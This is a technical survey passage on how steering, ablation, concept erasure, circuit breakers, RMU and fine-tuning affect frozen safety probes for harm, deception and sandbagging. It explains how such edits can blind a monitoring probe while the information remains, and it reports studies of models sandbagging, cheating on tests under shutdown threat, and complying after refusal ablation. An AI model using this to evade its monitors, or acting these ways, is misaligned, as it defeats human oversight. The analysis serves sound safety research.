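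Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the dose can vary between inputs. They scaled a rotation by a gate, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on how the activation already lies relative to the steering direction. For one truthfulness direction in Llama, the gate averaged 0.21 on neutral sentences and 0.43 on the test questions, so measuring on neutral text would have underestimated the dose on the test questions by about half. If doses vary this way around the point where the gap changes sign, a frozen probe will rank some cases correctly and others in reverse.

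### Completeness and selectivity

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) reports that suppressing the units most selective for a concept weakened a probe's evidence for the correct label without moving the probe towards any particular alternative. Boosting the units for another concept at the same time moved the probe's decision further.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed a way to measure how completely an edit changes a representation. In causal probing, researchers edit a model's representation of a property to find out whether the model uses that property. Canby et al. judge each edit with validation probes, trained separately from the probes that define the edit. A validation probe outputs a probability for each value of a property.

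Completeness compares those probabilities, P, with the ones that a perfect edit would produce, P*. The comparison uses the total variation distance D, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. A counterfactual edit aims to replace one value with another, so P* puts all the probability on the new value, and

completeness = 1 − D(P, P*)

A removal edit aims to leave no trace of the value, so P* is uniform over the n possible values, and

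completeness = 1 − (n/(n − 1)) × D(P, P*)

For a property with two values, the completeness of a counterfactual edit is the probability the validation probe gives the new value. If the probe gives one value a probability of 90% after a removal edit, D is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Selectivity measures how little the edit disturbs a property it was not aimed at. If Q and Q′ are the validation probe's probabilities for that property before and after the edit, and m is the largest distance possible from Q, then

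selectivity = 1 − D(Q′, Q)/m

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that does nothing gets no credit for its perfect selectivity.

If we use the frozen probe from the two-dimensional example as the validation probe and treat its decisions as probabilities of 0 or 1, the reflection of the first axis has a completeness of 0.758 and the full inversion has a completeness of 0.994.

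Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They used sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The target property was whether the subject (boy) is singular or plural, and the other property was whether the noun just before the verb (keys) is singular or plural. They used 40% of the sentences to train validation probes, another 40% to train the probes used to make the edits, and the rest for testing. For the validation probes, they chose sentences in which the two properties were independent, so that a probe for one could not rely on the other.

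These are the results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
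| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The three nonlinear methods adjust an activation in one or more steps until a small neural network predicts the new value. They were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, but no method was reliable in every layer.

The comparison between INLP and AlterRep is the most informative because both use the same set of linear classifiers. INLP removes the activation's components along the classifiers' directions. AlterRep also removes them, but then adds components that put the activation on the new value's side of the classifiers' decision boundaries. Completeness was 0.33 for INLP and 1.00 for AlterRep.

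Canby and colleagues think that removal scores badly because no real sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The validation probes were never trained on such an activation, so nothing in their training would lead them to output 50–50. Removal may also leave traces that the validation probes can still detect. The main results used neural-network probes, which can detect nonlinear traces, and removal scored higher on completeness when the validation probes were linear. Both explanations may be partly right.

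Like a validation probe, a frozen safety probe is applied to edited representations without being retrained. High completeness therefore means that an edit can make the safety probe misclassify a state, but the original value may still be recoverable. For example, if an edit swaps singular and plural in every case, completeness is perfect, yet flipping the sign of the probe's output recovers every original value.

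### When flipping the sign helps

Probes with reversed rankings occur in real models. In five open models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, probes trained to detect deception in role-play had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately answers test questions wrongly. Multiplying the scores by −1 raised the AUROCs to between about 0.73 and 0.84. Probes trained on sandbagging itself reached 0.99 to 1.00.

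As in the example, the refit probe does best, the flipped probe comes next, and the frozen probe is worse than chance. But these tests used different data on the same model, so they are not evidence that an edit inverted anything. The role-play data was free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data was multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned features of the format.

Kumar found reversals of the same kind, again by changing the data and keeping the model fixed. Kumar trained probes on deliberately false answers to factual questions and tested them on statements that contradict the model's own apparent beliefs. The AUROC was 0.217 in the 1B-parameter Gemma model, 0.215 in the 4B model and 0.147 in the 27B model, but 0.753 in the 12B model. In the two larger models, Kumar also retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the new data, but this didn't help on average.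 Always flipping the sign would have raised the AUROC to 0.853 in the 27B model but lowered it to 0.247 in the 12B model.

Choosing the correct sign requires labelled examples of the new kind, because it can't be determined from the scores alone. If the reversal is strong, a few examples may be enough. After the reflection of the first axis, one random pair of a harmful and a benign case indicates the correct sign with a probability of 0.839. At a dose of 1.56, no number of labels would help to choose a sign, though the labels could still be used to fit a new probe.

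## What probes read after steering and directional ablation

When a probe reads a later layer than the edited one, the formulas for steering and ablation only approximate its score. The size of the error depends on how the layers in between respond to the edit.

### From the steered layer to the probe

Suppose steering adds αv to the residual stream at one layer, and a frozen probe reads the stream several layers later. Each layer in between now computes its output from a steered activation. By the time the stream reaches the probe, the activation has changed by αv + R, where R is the sum of the changes in those outputs. The score therefore changes by

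α(w·v) + w·R

The first term is the same for every prompt, but the second varies because the layers are nonlinear and attention, which moves information between tokens, mixes in the effects of steering on other tokens.

In the two-dimensional example, steering by −4 along the first axis lowered every score by 3.2 and cut recall from 0.994 to 0.242. If later layers write back 3 of those 4 units, the score falls by only 0.8 and recall is 0.955. If the amount written back varies between prompts, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the scores spread out and recall drops to 0.908. This variation also lowers the AUROC from 0.9998 to 0.997, whereas a constant shift would leave it unchanged.

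*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors at different layers of a model to study how reinforcement learning improves reasoning. It compared the shift that an early vector causes at a later layer with that layer's own steering vector. The cosine between the two dropped quickly as the distance between layers grew, until they were nearly at right angles. These angles suggest that a probe pointing along the later layer's own vector would barely register the earlier steering, even if the steering worked, though the comparison involved no probe.

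The original vector can still matter many layers after it is added. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, which removes αv but keeps the changes made by the layers in between. In all fourteen cases, on word tasks in a Qwen and a Llama model, the subtraction eliminated the steering effect unless it came late. The earliest block at which much of the effect survived subtraction ranged from 22 to 24 in Qwen and from 18 to 25 in Llama. The model therefore still depended on the added vector itself for most of the network. Whether a probe registers that vector depends on w·v at the probe's layer.

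### Steering that fades

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) measured how far a steering effect extends. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence, and fitted linear probes to predict those ratings from the activations. The layer 9 probes had a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then used a probe's weights as a steering vector.

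Bigelow and colleagues fitted probes on ordinary activations and applied them, without refitting, to steered ones. The probes measured emotions in stories, not harm. When the researchers steered at layer 8 alone, the probes detected the change there, but it disappeared within a few layers and the model's ratings stayed the same. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the change lasted to the output and the ratings shifted.

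Their explanation is that later layers correct the edit, which they call self-repair. This is plausible, but the probe readings don't establish it. Each layer has its own probe, and a later probe may point at right angles to the added vector v, in which case its reading would be normal even if v were still in the residual stream. Self-repair also doesn't undo every single-layer edit. When Bigelow and colleagues steered with the difference between two mean activations, editing one layer was enough to change the ratings. That fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best directions for probing tend to be worse for steering.

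*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found similar fading in diffusion language models, which refine a whole noisy text over many steps instead of writing one token after another. Its probes, also frozen, estimate how far the refinement has progressed. After steering at layer 6, their readings drifted back and, in the final blocks, nearly matched those without steering. With extreme steering targets, however, a gap persisted into the deeper layers.

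If harmful intent behaves like this, a probe at the steered layer could miss a state that a probe a few layers later would still flag. The opposite error is also possible, since in the story experiment a probe at layer 8 detected a change of emotion that never appeared in the model's answers.

### Benign steering that blurs harmful and harmless requests

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two steering vectors of this kind on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. For the first, they paired 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, then extracted the main direction separating the two. Adding this vector makes the model more compliant. They built the second from 400 prompts with and without a request to answer in JSON, a structured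 data format.

Both vectors worked as intended. In Gemma, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%. But both also made the models less safe. Xiong and colleagues sent the models 400 undisguised harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The compliance vector raised the share of requests that Llama-3 answered harmfully from 2% to 38.5% (4% to 36% in an appendix), and the JSON vector raised Llama-2's share from 0% to 11.5%. An automated jailbreak that rewrites requests succeeded on Llama-2 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and about 89% with the JSON vector.

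Xiong and colleagues found that, before steering, a linear probe distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy across the layers. For the steered model, they used t-SNE, which reduces activations to a two-dimensional map, and drew a straight line on the layer 30 map to separate harmful from harmless prompts. After compliance steering, 60.8% of the harmful prompts were on the harmless side of the line, and after JSON steering 58.2% were.

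These percentages are not the miss rate of a frozen probe, because a straight line on a t-SNE map does not correspond to a flat boundary in the original space. t-SNE keeps similar activations close together but distorts distances. Xiong and colleagues describe the line as illustrative. They reported the probe's accuracy only before steering, so their claim that a frozen probe would stop detecting harmful states is an inference, supported only by the formula for steering.

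The map also predicts behaviour poorly. The two vectors moved almost the same share of harmful prompts across the line. But on harmful prompts from another test set, SorryBench, the compliance vector cut Llama-3's refusal rate from 86% to 30%, while the JSON vector cut it only to 83%.

The same paper also offers an explanation in which the harmful signal need not change. Steering altered the model's token probabilities most in the first few tokens of the answer, where the model normally starts to refuse. Once an answer has begun with "Sure", the model tends to keep complying. If this is the main cause, a probe for harmful requests could keep flagging them while the model complies.

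The probe's layer also matters, because the compliance vector acts at layers 15 and 17 to 24. A probe at layer 14 or earlier would give a prompt the same score as it did before steering. A probe after layer 24 would read activations changed by nine successive additions, whose effect is less likely to fade than that of one.

Xiong and colleagues reduced the damage by building a vector from both kinds of prompt. They paired 50 harmless prompts with compliant openings and 50 harmful prompts with refusals. With this vector, Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 5% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 36% with the original compliance vector. It refused 1% of harmless requests.

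### Harmfulness without refusal

A model can recognise a request as harmful and still not refuse it, because it represents harmfulness and refusal partly separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), the main paper on this separation, compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the formatting tokens that follow it to mark the end of the user's turn. At the instruction's last token, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful. At the later position, they cluster by whether the model refuses, which doesn't always match whether the request is harmful.

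Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can cause refusals, so refusals alone can't tell the two apart. But in a task the study designed to distinguish them, steering along the two directions had opposite effects. The formatting tokens also contribute to refusal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 96% of harmful requests with these tokens and 58.9% without them.

The token position a frozen probe reads may determine whether it still works after the refusal direction r is ablated. At the instruction's last token, a harmfulness probe may point nearly at right angles to r, so ablating r would hardly change its score. At the formatting tokens, a probe fitted to harmfulness labels may learn refusal instead, since the baseline model refuses most harmful requests. That probe would probably stop detecting harmful requests after the ablation. Both are predictions from the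 geometry, not measurements. The perfect scores in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* don't test these predictions, because the scores came from refit probes.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measures how well a linear probe can read harmfulness from the residual stream and how much each part of a layer pushes the stream towards refusal. In safety-trained models, the feed-forward parts (MLPs) of late layers do more of this pushing than they did before post-training. An edit confined to those layers could therefore stop refusals without changing what a probe in the middle of the network reads.

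Harmfulness can remain readable after someone removes a direction that a harmfulness probe uses. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each kind of harm, such as weapons, employment scams and racial hate. The probes read the output of the attention part of each layer, not the residual stream. They then removed each probe's direction from the activations and fitted a new probe for the same kind of harm. The mean AUROC was about 0.97 for the original probes and about 0.96 for the new ones.

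Shah and colleagues stacked the 55 probes' weight vectors into a matrix. In every layer except the second-to-last, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the matrix's squared length. The probes for different kinds of harm therefore point in nearly the same direction, and the refit probes use something outside it.

This may be partly because a probe's direction w need not match the difference δ between the class means. If the cosine between them is 0.5, removing w still leaves the means 87% as far apart as before, and a new probe can use the remaining difference. The data could also have made the task easy, since each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts and all 55 shared a small set of harmless ones. On other datasets, the mean accuracy was 0.65.

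A frozen probe would be at chance here, because the edit removes the probe's own direction.

### Removing a direction without changing the behaviour

Shah and colleagues also removed the directions inside the running model, at five layers, and tested the model on 100 harmful requests. Removing all 55 directions hardly changed its behaviour: 91% of responses were safe, compared with 89% without ablation. Removing only the main shared direction gave the same figure. But steering along that direction greatly increased the share of safe responses, to nearly all of them at high strength. Steering can push an activation well outside its usual range, whereas ablation can only remove the component already there.

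*Emotion steering moves cheat*, an independent post submitted to LessWrong, reports a similar null result for cheating. The evidence is weak because the experiments cover one small model, Gemma-2-2B, and the site's automated check rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models. In the main scenario, the model has failed a coding test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again, but it can fake a pass by setting a variable, which it did in 26% of runs.

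The author fitted a linear probe to predict cheating from the activations during a response, then subtracted the probe's direction at every token of new responses. In five of six comparisons, the cheating rate changed by no more than ten percentage points, according to both language models that judged the responses. In the sixth, it fell by 30 points according to only one of the judges. With 30 to 50 responses in each group, the experiment could have missed a change of about 20 points in any single comparison.

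If the edit removes the direction completely, a frozen probe at that layer would again perform at chance, while the model continued to cheat at about the same rate as before. This is inferred rather than measured with a probe.

The decision to cheat may not depend on anything the probe found. Related probes, which read the activations before the response began, had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 within one experimental condition but were near chance on conditions they weren't trained on. The post attributes the null result to the type of edit, because adding emotion vectors did change the cheating rate. But the experiments added one set of vectors and suppressed another, so the choice of direction could equally explain the difference.

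Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Polished but Unresolved*, applied a frozen probe after steering and found that its score and the agent's behaviour changed together. They studied a travel-planning agent built on Qwen3-14B, which sometimes submits a polished plan that ignores some of the user's requirements. Their probe detected the moments before these premature submissions with an AUROC of 0.916. They subtracted one of three vectors during the first tokens of an action, read the probe at the start of the next action, and recorded how often the agent kept working instead of submitting too early.

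| Vector subtracted | Probe score before → after | Share that kept working before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Premature minus sound submission | 0.67 → 0.53 | 0.28 → 0.38 |
| Premature submission minus useful work | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.28 → 0.41 |
| The same, without the general tendency to submit | 0.65 → 0.62 | 0.28 → 0.35 |

The probe score and behaviour change in the same direction in every row, but the sizes of the changes don't match. The second vector barely changed the score but had the largest effect on behaviour. The scores also leave out runs that ended immediately, so the scores before and after the edit may not cover the same runs. A small change in a probe's score therefore doesn't show that an edit had a small effect.

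### Behaviour that returns by another route

An ablated behaviour can return without the model using the removed direction again. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built refusal ablation into the weights of five models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. If W is a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream and d is the refusal direction with length one, the edit replaces W with

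W − d(dᵀW)

so that the matrix can no longer write anything along d. For two of the models, they used a weaker version that removes only part of this component.

The edit lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which they estimate about 0.1% of answers are refusals, and the rate rose to 61%. The same training raised the unedited models' rate only from 90% to 94%. Reinforcement learning on a different dataset left the edited models at 7%, so further training does not always restore refusal.

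Glass and colleagues found that the fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit's change to the weights in any of their 20 runs, which included a second kind of edit. They conclude that the models refuse through some other pathway, which they did not identify.

They measured weights and answers but ran no probes, so we can only infer what a frozen probe would read. In the three Llama models, which had the full edit, fine-tuning restored less than 2% of the weights' original ability to write along d. A refusal probe pointing along d would therefore probably read almost nothing, even though these models again refused 45% to 63% of the harmful requests. A probe pointing in another direction might detect that refusal had returned.

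### Traces that steering leaves

Steering can hide a state from a probe and still be detectable itself. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studied models trained to detect when they are being steered. For 18 concepts left out of training, the change caused by steering turned steadily towards one shared direction between layers 28 and 41. The signal did not depend on a few components, since disabling the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. A linear probe along the shared direction could in principle read the same signal. But a model that has not been trained to detect steering may not gather the traces in one direction.

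In the two-dimensional example, a second probe could help detect steering. Its weights are (0.6, −0.8), at right angles to the difference between harmful and benign cases. Both classes have a mean score of 1.8 on this probe before steering and −0.6 after steering by −4 along the first axis. The probe doesn't separate harmful from benign cases, but it separates steered from unsteered activations with an AUROC of 0.955.

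This fails if the steering vector lies along the class difference, because the second probe's score stays the same. Steering by the whole difference, (−4, −3), moves harmful activations exactly to where benign ones used to be, so no probe could tell the steered harmful activations from the original benign ones. But if the developer steers every request, the benign activations move too, and their mean score on the original probe falls from −0.1 to −5.1. That drop in ordinary traffic would reveal the edit, even though each harmful request looked benign.

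## Erasing or rerouting a concept

After most of the edits described so far, a refit probe could still find the harmful signal. Concept erasure is meant to prevent this by removing everything a linear classifier could use. Circuit breakers and RMU instead retrain the model to move its harmful activations to a different part of activation space. Most erasure research concerns gender or race, because researchers wanted to stop classifiers from using those attributes, but the geometry is the same for harm.

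### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which repeats directional ablation until no linear classifier works.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations. Call its weights w₁.
2. Remove each activation's component along w₁. What remains lies in the null space of w₁, the set of vectors whose product with w₁ is zero, so this classifier now gives every case the same score.
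3. Train a second classifier on the projected activations and remove its direction, w₂. Continue until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones. For a concept with two values, each round costs one dimension.

One round is rarely enough because w₁ usually points in a different direction from δ, the difference between the class means, so part of δ remains. In the two-dimensional example, w₁ and δ point the same way, so INLP would finish after one round.

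Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0% on the edited vectors.

Removing the difference between the class means takes one projection. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that this protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. The refusal direction is also a difference between class means. If it were ablated from the same activations that defined it, a linear probe refit afterward would therefore be unable to separate refused requests from answered ones.

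### Least-squares concept erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant prediction if and only if every class has the same mean activation. This explains why one projection can be enough to prevent any linear classifier from detecting a concept.

The proof first considers the case where the class means coincide. Any linear score then has the same average in every class. Logistic regression and similar methods use a convex loss, one whose curve bends upwards, so replacing every score with that average never increases the expected loss. If the means differ, adding a small linear term along the difference can always reduce a constant predictor's loss.

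Many edits make the means coincide. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance, among edits that apply a matrix and add a constant:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean over all cases. W whitens the activations, which means that it rescales them to have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. With two classes, and a covariance matrix Σ (now taken over all cases) that has an inverse, the formula becomes

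r(h) = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction measures how far the activation lies along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction a least-squares probe would use. The edit then subtracts that multiple of δ. LEACE therefore uses one direction to detect the concept and another to remove it, which is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best directions for the two tasks differ.

In the two-dimensional example, both directions are (0.8, 0.6). With equal numbers of harmful and benign cases, the overall mean μ is (3, 0). LEACE therefore sets each case's component along the probe's direction to its value at μ, so every case scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and the AUROC is 0.5. Since 2.4 is also the threshold, the probe would flag every case in exact arithmetic, but in practice rounding errors would decide each one.

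Refitting the probe would not help, and neither would using a nonlinear one, because the only coordinate left is along (0.6, −0.8), where both classes have a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 1.

LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP when a concept has many values. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

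### What a linear probe can still find

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that, even for linear probes, the guarantee holds only on the data used to fit the eraser, and that equal class means do not force every linear score to an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose nine in ten harmful cases score 1, the tenth scores −9, and every benign case scores 0. Both classes average 0, so a logistic regression on this score would fit a constant. Yet if we pair each harmful case with each benign one, the harmful case scores higher in 90% of pairs. So a frozen probe could in principle detect cases that a refit probe misses after erasure, although this requires a very lopsided distribution of scores.

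Information can also survive within subgroups. Suppose 75% of harmful requests are about hacking and 25% about medicine, while for benign requests the shares are reversed. After erasure, some linear score might look like this:

| Topic | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0 | 1 |
| Medicine | 2 | 3 |

Both classes average 1.5 and the overall AUROC is 0.44. Within either topic, though, the score separates harmful from benign requests perfectly.

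He et al. found this kind of leakage after LEACE in all four vision models they tested on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In chest X-rays, a probe could still detect which patients had a chest tube among those with the same diagnosis. They also proved that when two labels are associated, no edit can equalise the means both overall and within each subgroup unless it removes the linear signal for the subgroup. An eraser fitted on a mixed set of harmful requests could therefore pass an overall test and still leave harm detectable within each topic.

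### Equal means, unequal spreads

In a variant of the two-dimensional example, harmful activations have a standard deviation of 3 along (0.6, −0.8), while benign ones still have 1. LEACE performs the same edit as before because the class means haven't changed. Both classes average 1.8 on the remaining coordinate, t, and a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

A quadratic probe that scores each case by (t − 1.8)² has an AUROC of 0.795, because harmful cases tend to lie further from the centre, 1.8, than harmless ones. If it flags every case more than 2 units from the centre, its recall is 0.50 and its false-positive rate is 0.05.

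The model's later layers can do the same calculation. If the next layer computes the distance |t − 1.8|, that distance averages 2.39 for harmful states and 0.80 for benign ones, so a refit linear probe can work there even if one fails at the erased layer.

To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues erase the concept at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser on activations that the earlier erasers have changed. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised LLaMA-7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

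### Erasing nonlinear traces

One extension of linear erasure is to pass the activations through a fixed nonlinear function and erase the concept linearly from the result. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in those features, so another nonlinear probe can still detect the concept.

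Their method instead trains a network to minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between many smooth functions of the activation and many of the label. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the activation and label are independent, so that no probe could extract information about the label from the activation.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) combines HSIC with an autoencoder. An encoder compresses each activation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept label. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between code and label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it.

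They tested the codes with several kinds of probe, each trained from scratch. These are the accuracies on BERT representations, in percent, for gender in short biographies and for dialect in two sets of tweets:

| Data | Majority guess | Four-layer network | Kernel SVM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 53.7 | 55.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 |
| Tweets labelled for mentions | 50.1 | 52.9 | 56.0 | 57.3 |
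| Tweets labelled for sentiment | 63.1 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 62.4 |

A kernel SVM draws a curved boundary, and a nearest-neighbour probe predicts each label from those of the most similar cases. The nearest-neighbour probe detected the most leakage on the first two datasets and the least on the third. On the tweets labelled for mentions, the network alone would have detected a leak of 2.8 percentage points, while the nearest-neighbour probe detected 7.2.

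Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without training a probe, by checking whether the HSIC on held-out data was larger than with shuffled labels. They ran the test on 20 separate samples of each size, so about one false alarm in every 20 is expected. With 1,000 cases per sample, the test detected no dependence in the codes for either set of tweets. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 samples of the tweets labelled for mentions and 10 of those labelled for sentiment, even though every probe on the sentiment tweets had come within one point of the majority guess. The failure of several probes is therefore good evidence that little information about the concept is easy to read from the codes, but some may remain.

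Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, because in the worst case a model could store a concept in encrypted form.

### Frozen and refit probes on toxic prompts

Simai and colleagues also edited activations of Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of toxic and non-toxic prompts, just before the output layer. This test is their closest to safety monitoring, although the probes were neural networks rather than linear classifiers. They compared four edits that turn toxic activations into non-toxic ones. Some of these edits can be reversed, so they also trained probes after undoing them.

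| Edit | Toxic cases the frozen probe missed | Refit accuracy | Refit accuracy with the edit undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 86.8% | – |
| Matching the class means | 79.5% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Adding a steering vector | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Matching means and covariances | 93.7% | 71.3% | 84.9% |
| Replacement by the autoencoder | 92.9% | 77.1% | No inverse |

After the steering vector was applied, the frozen probe missed almost every toxic case, while the refit probe detected them all and did better than on unedited activations. A shift applied equally to every case could not cause this improvement, so the edit probably depended on the label and added a detectable signal of its own.

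Matching means and covariances gave the lowest refit accuracy, close to the 71.4% achievable from a prompt's topic alone. But undoing the edit recovered most of the information, so the edit had only made it harder to read. The autoencoder's replacement cannot be undone, and accuracy stayed at 77.1%. It also ruined the model's writing, raising perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is) from 3.44 to 2,807.

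### Circuit breakers and RMU

The methods described so far edit activations directly. Circuit breakers and RMU instead train the model to produce different activations for harmful text. The training uses a set of harmful examples and a set of ordinary examples whose activations should stay the same.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train LoRA adapters with two loss terms. Let h be the original model's activation on a harmful text and h′ the retrained model's activation on the same text, with g and g′ the same pair for an ordinary text. The terms are

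rerouting: max(0, cos(h, h′))

retaining: ‖g − g′‖

The first term is zero once the new harmful activation is at an angle of 90 degrees or more to the old one. The second term is the distance that ordinary activations have moved. At the start of training, all the weight is on the rerouting term, and by the end the two terms have equal weight. Models that already refuse harmful requests seldom enter the states that this training targets, so Zou and colleagues often delete the user's request from the harmful examples and keep only the harmful answer.

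RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is an earlier method from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It is intended to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. It replaces the rerouting term with

‖h′ − au‖

where u is a fixed random vector and a is a large constant. Harmful activations therefore move towards one arbitrary, distant point.

Neither loss mentions a probe, but in the two-dimensional example both can silence one. Suppose circuit-breaker training turns the harmful cloud by exactly 90 degrees about the origin and leaves the benign cloud in place. The harmful mean (5, 1.5) can go to either of two places:

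| New harmful mean | Mean score | Frozen recall | Frozen AUROC | Refit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.5, 5) | 1.8 | 0.274 | 0.910 | above 0.9999 |
| (1.5, −5) | −1.8 | below 0.001 | 0.115 | 0.994 |

The loss is zero at both. The frozen probe misses most or all of the harmful cases, while a refit probe identifies nearly all of them.

If RMU uses a random target vector of length 20 in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the vector's component along w is typically 20/√4096, or about 0.3. Harmful cases would then score close to b, which is 0 in the example and well below the threshold of 2.4. A refit probe would separate them easily, because they would lie about 20 units from where they were. These predictions follow from the loss terms and assume a loss of zero, which real training won't reach exactly.

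### What a silent probe means after rerouting

If a probe doesn't flag a harmful request after rerouting, that is a miss if its labels describe requests, but it may be correct if they describe answers, because the model may no longer comply. In Zou and colleagues' tests without an attack, circuit breakers reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with from 12.4% to 1.2%. Averaged over that test and nine kinds of attack, the share fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, barely changed (8.05 to 8.00).

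These figures support the claim that the behaviour had largely disappeared under the attacks tested. Zou and colleagues go further, describing the method as removing the model's ability to produce harmful outputs. But the loss only requires activations on the training examples to point in new directions, and the information could still be present in those activations.

A refit probe that separates harmful from ordinary text cannot settle whether a concept was erased or rerouted, since rerouting may make harmful text stand out. For RMU, a more useful probe would be one trained to predict the correct answers to questions about the hazardous subject. If every activation on that subject landed on the same point, a probe at that layer could identify the subject but not the answers. Even if a probe could predict the answers, the model might not use that information. Canby and colleagues make a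 similar distinction between what a model could learn to use after more training and what it already uses.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU can lower a model's score on hazardous biology questions without greatly lowering its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It also notes that the weight changes are not interpretable, so inspecting them won't show whether the knowledge has been removed or is still there but inaccessible.

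What a probe can detect also depends on its layer. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as acting within a small window of layers. A probe before that window would receive the same activations as in the baseline model, so it could still detect whatever it detected there about the hazardous subject, even if the model can no longer answer questions about it.

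## Fine-tuning that turns the harmful signal away from the probe

Circuit breakers move harmful activations on purpose, but ordinary fine-tuning can also move them by accident because its loss depends only on the model's output text. If training moves the harmful signal to another direction and the later layers adjust, the model can answer as well as before. The frozen probe still uses the old direction, so it is worse at ranking harmful cases above harmless ones, even though a refit probe could still separate them.

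### How an adapter turns the class difference

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) builds its addition to the weights from two small matrices, A and B. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

Wx + BAx

The matrix A compresses x to a few numbers, often 16, and B expands them back to full size. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. QLoRA trains the same kind of adapter but stores each number in W in 4 bits to save memory.

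Let Δ be the difference between the layer's mean inputs for harmful and benign cases. If those inputs stay the same, the adapter changes the class difference from δ to

δ + BAΔ

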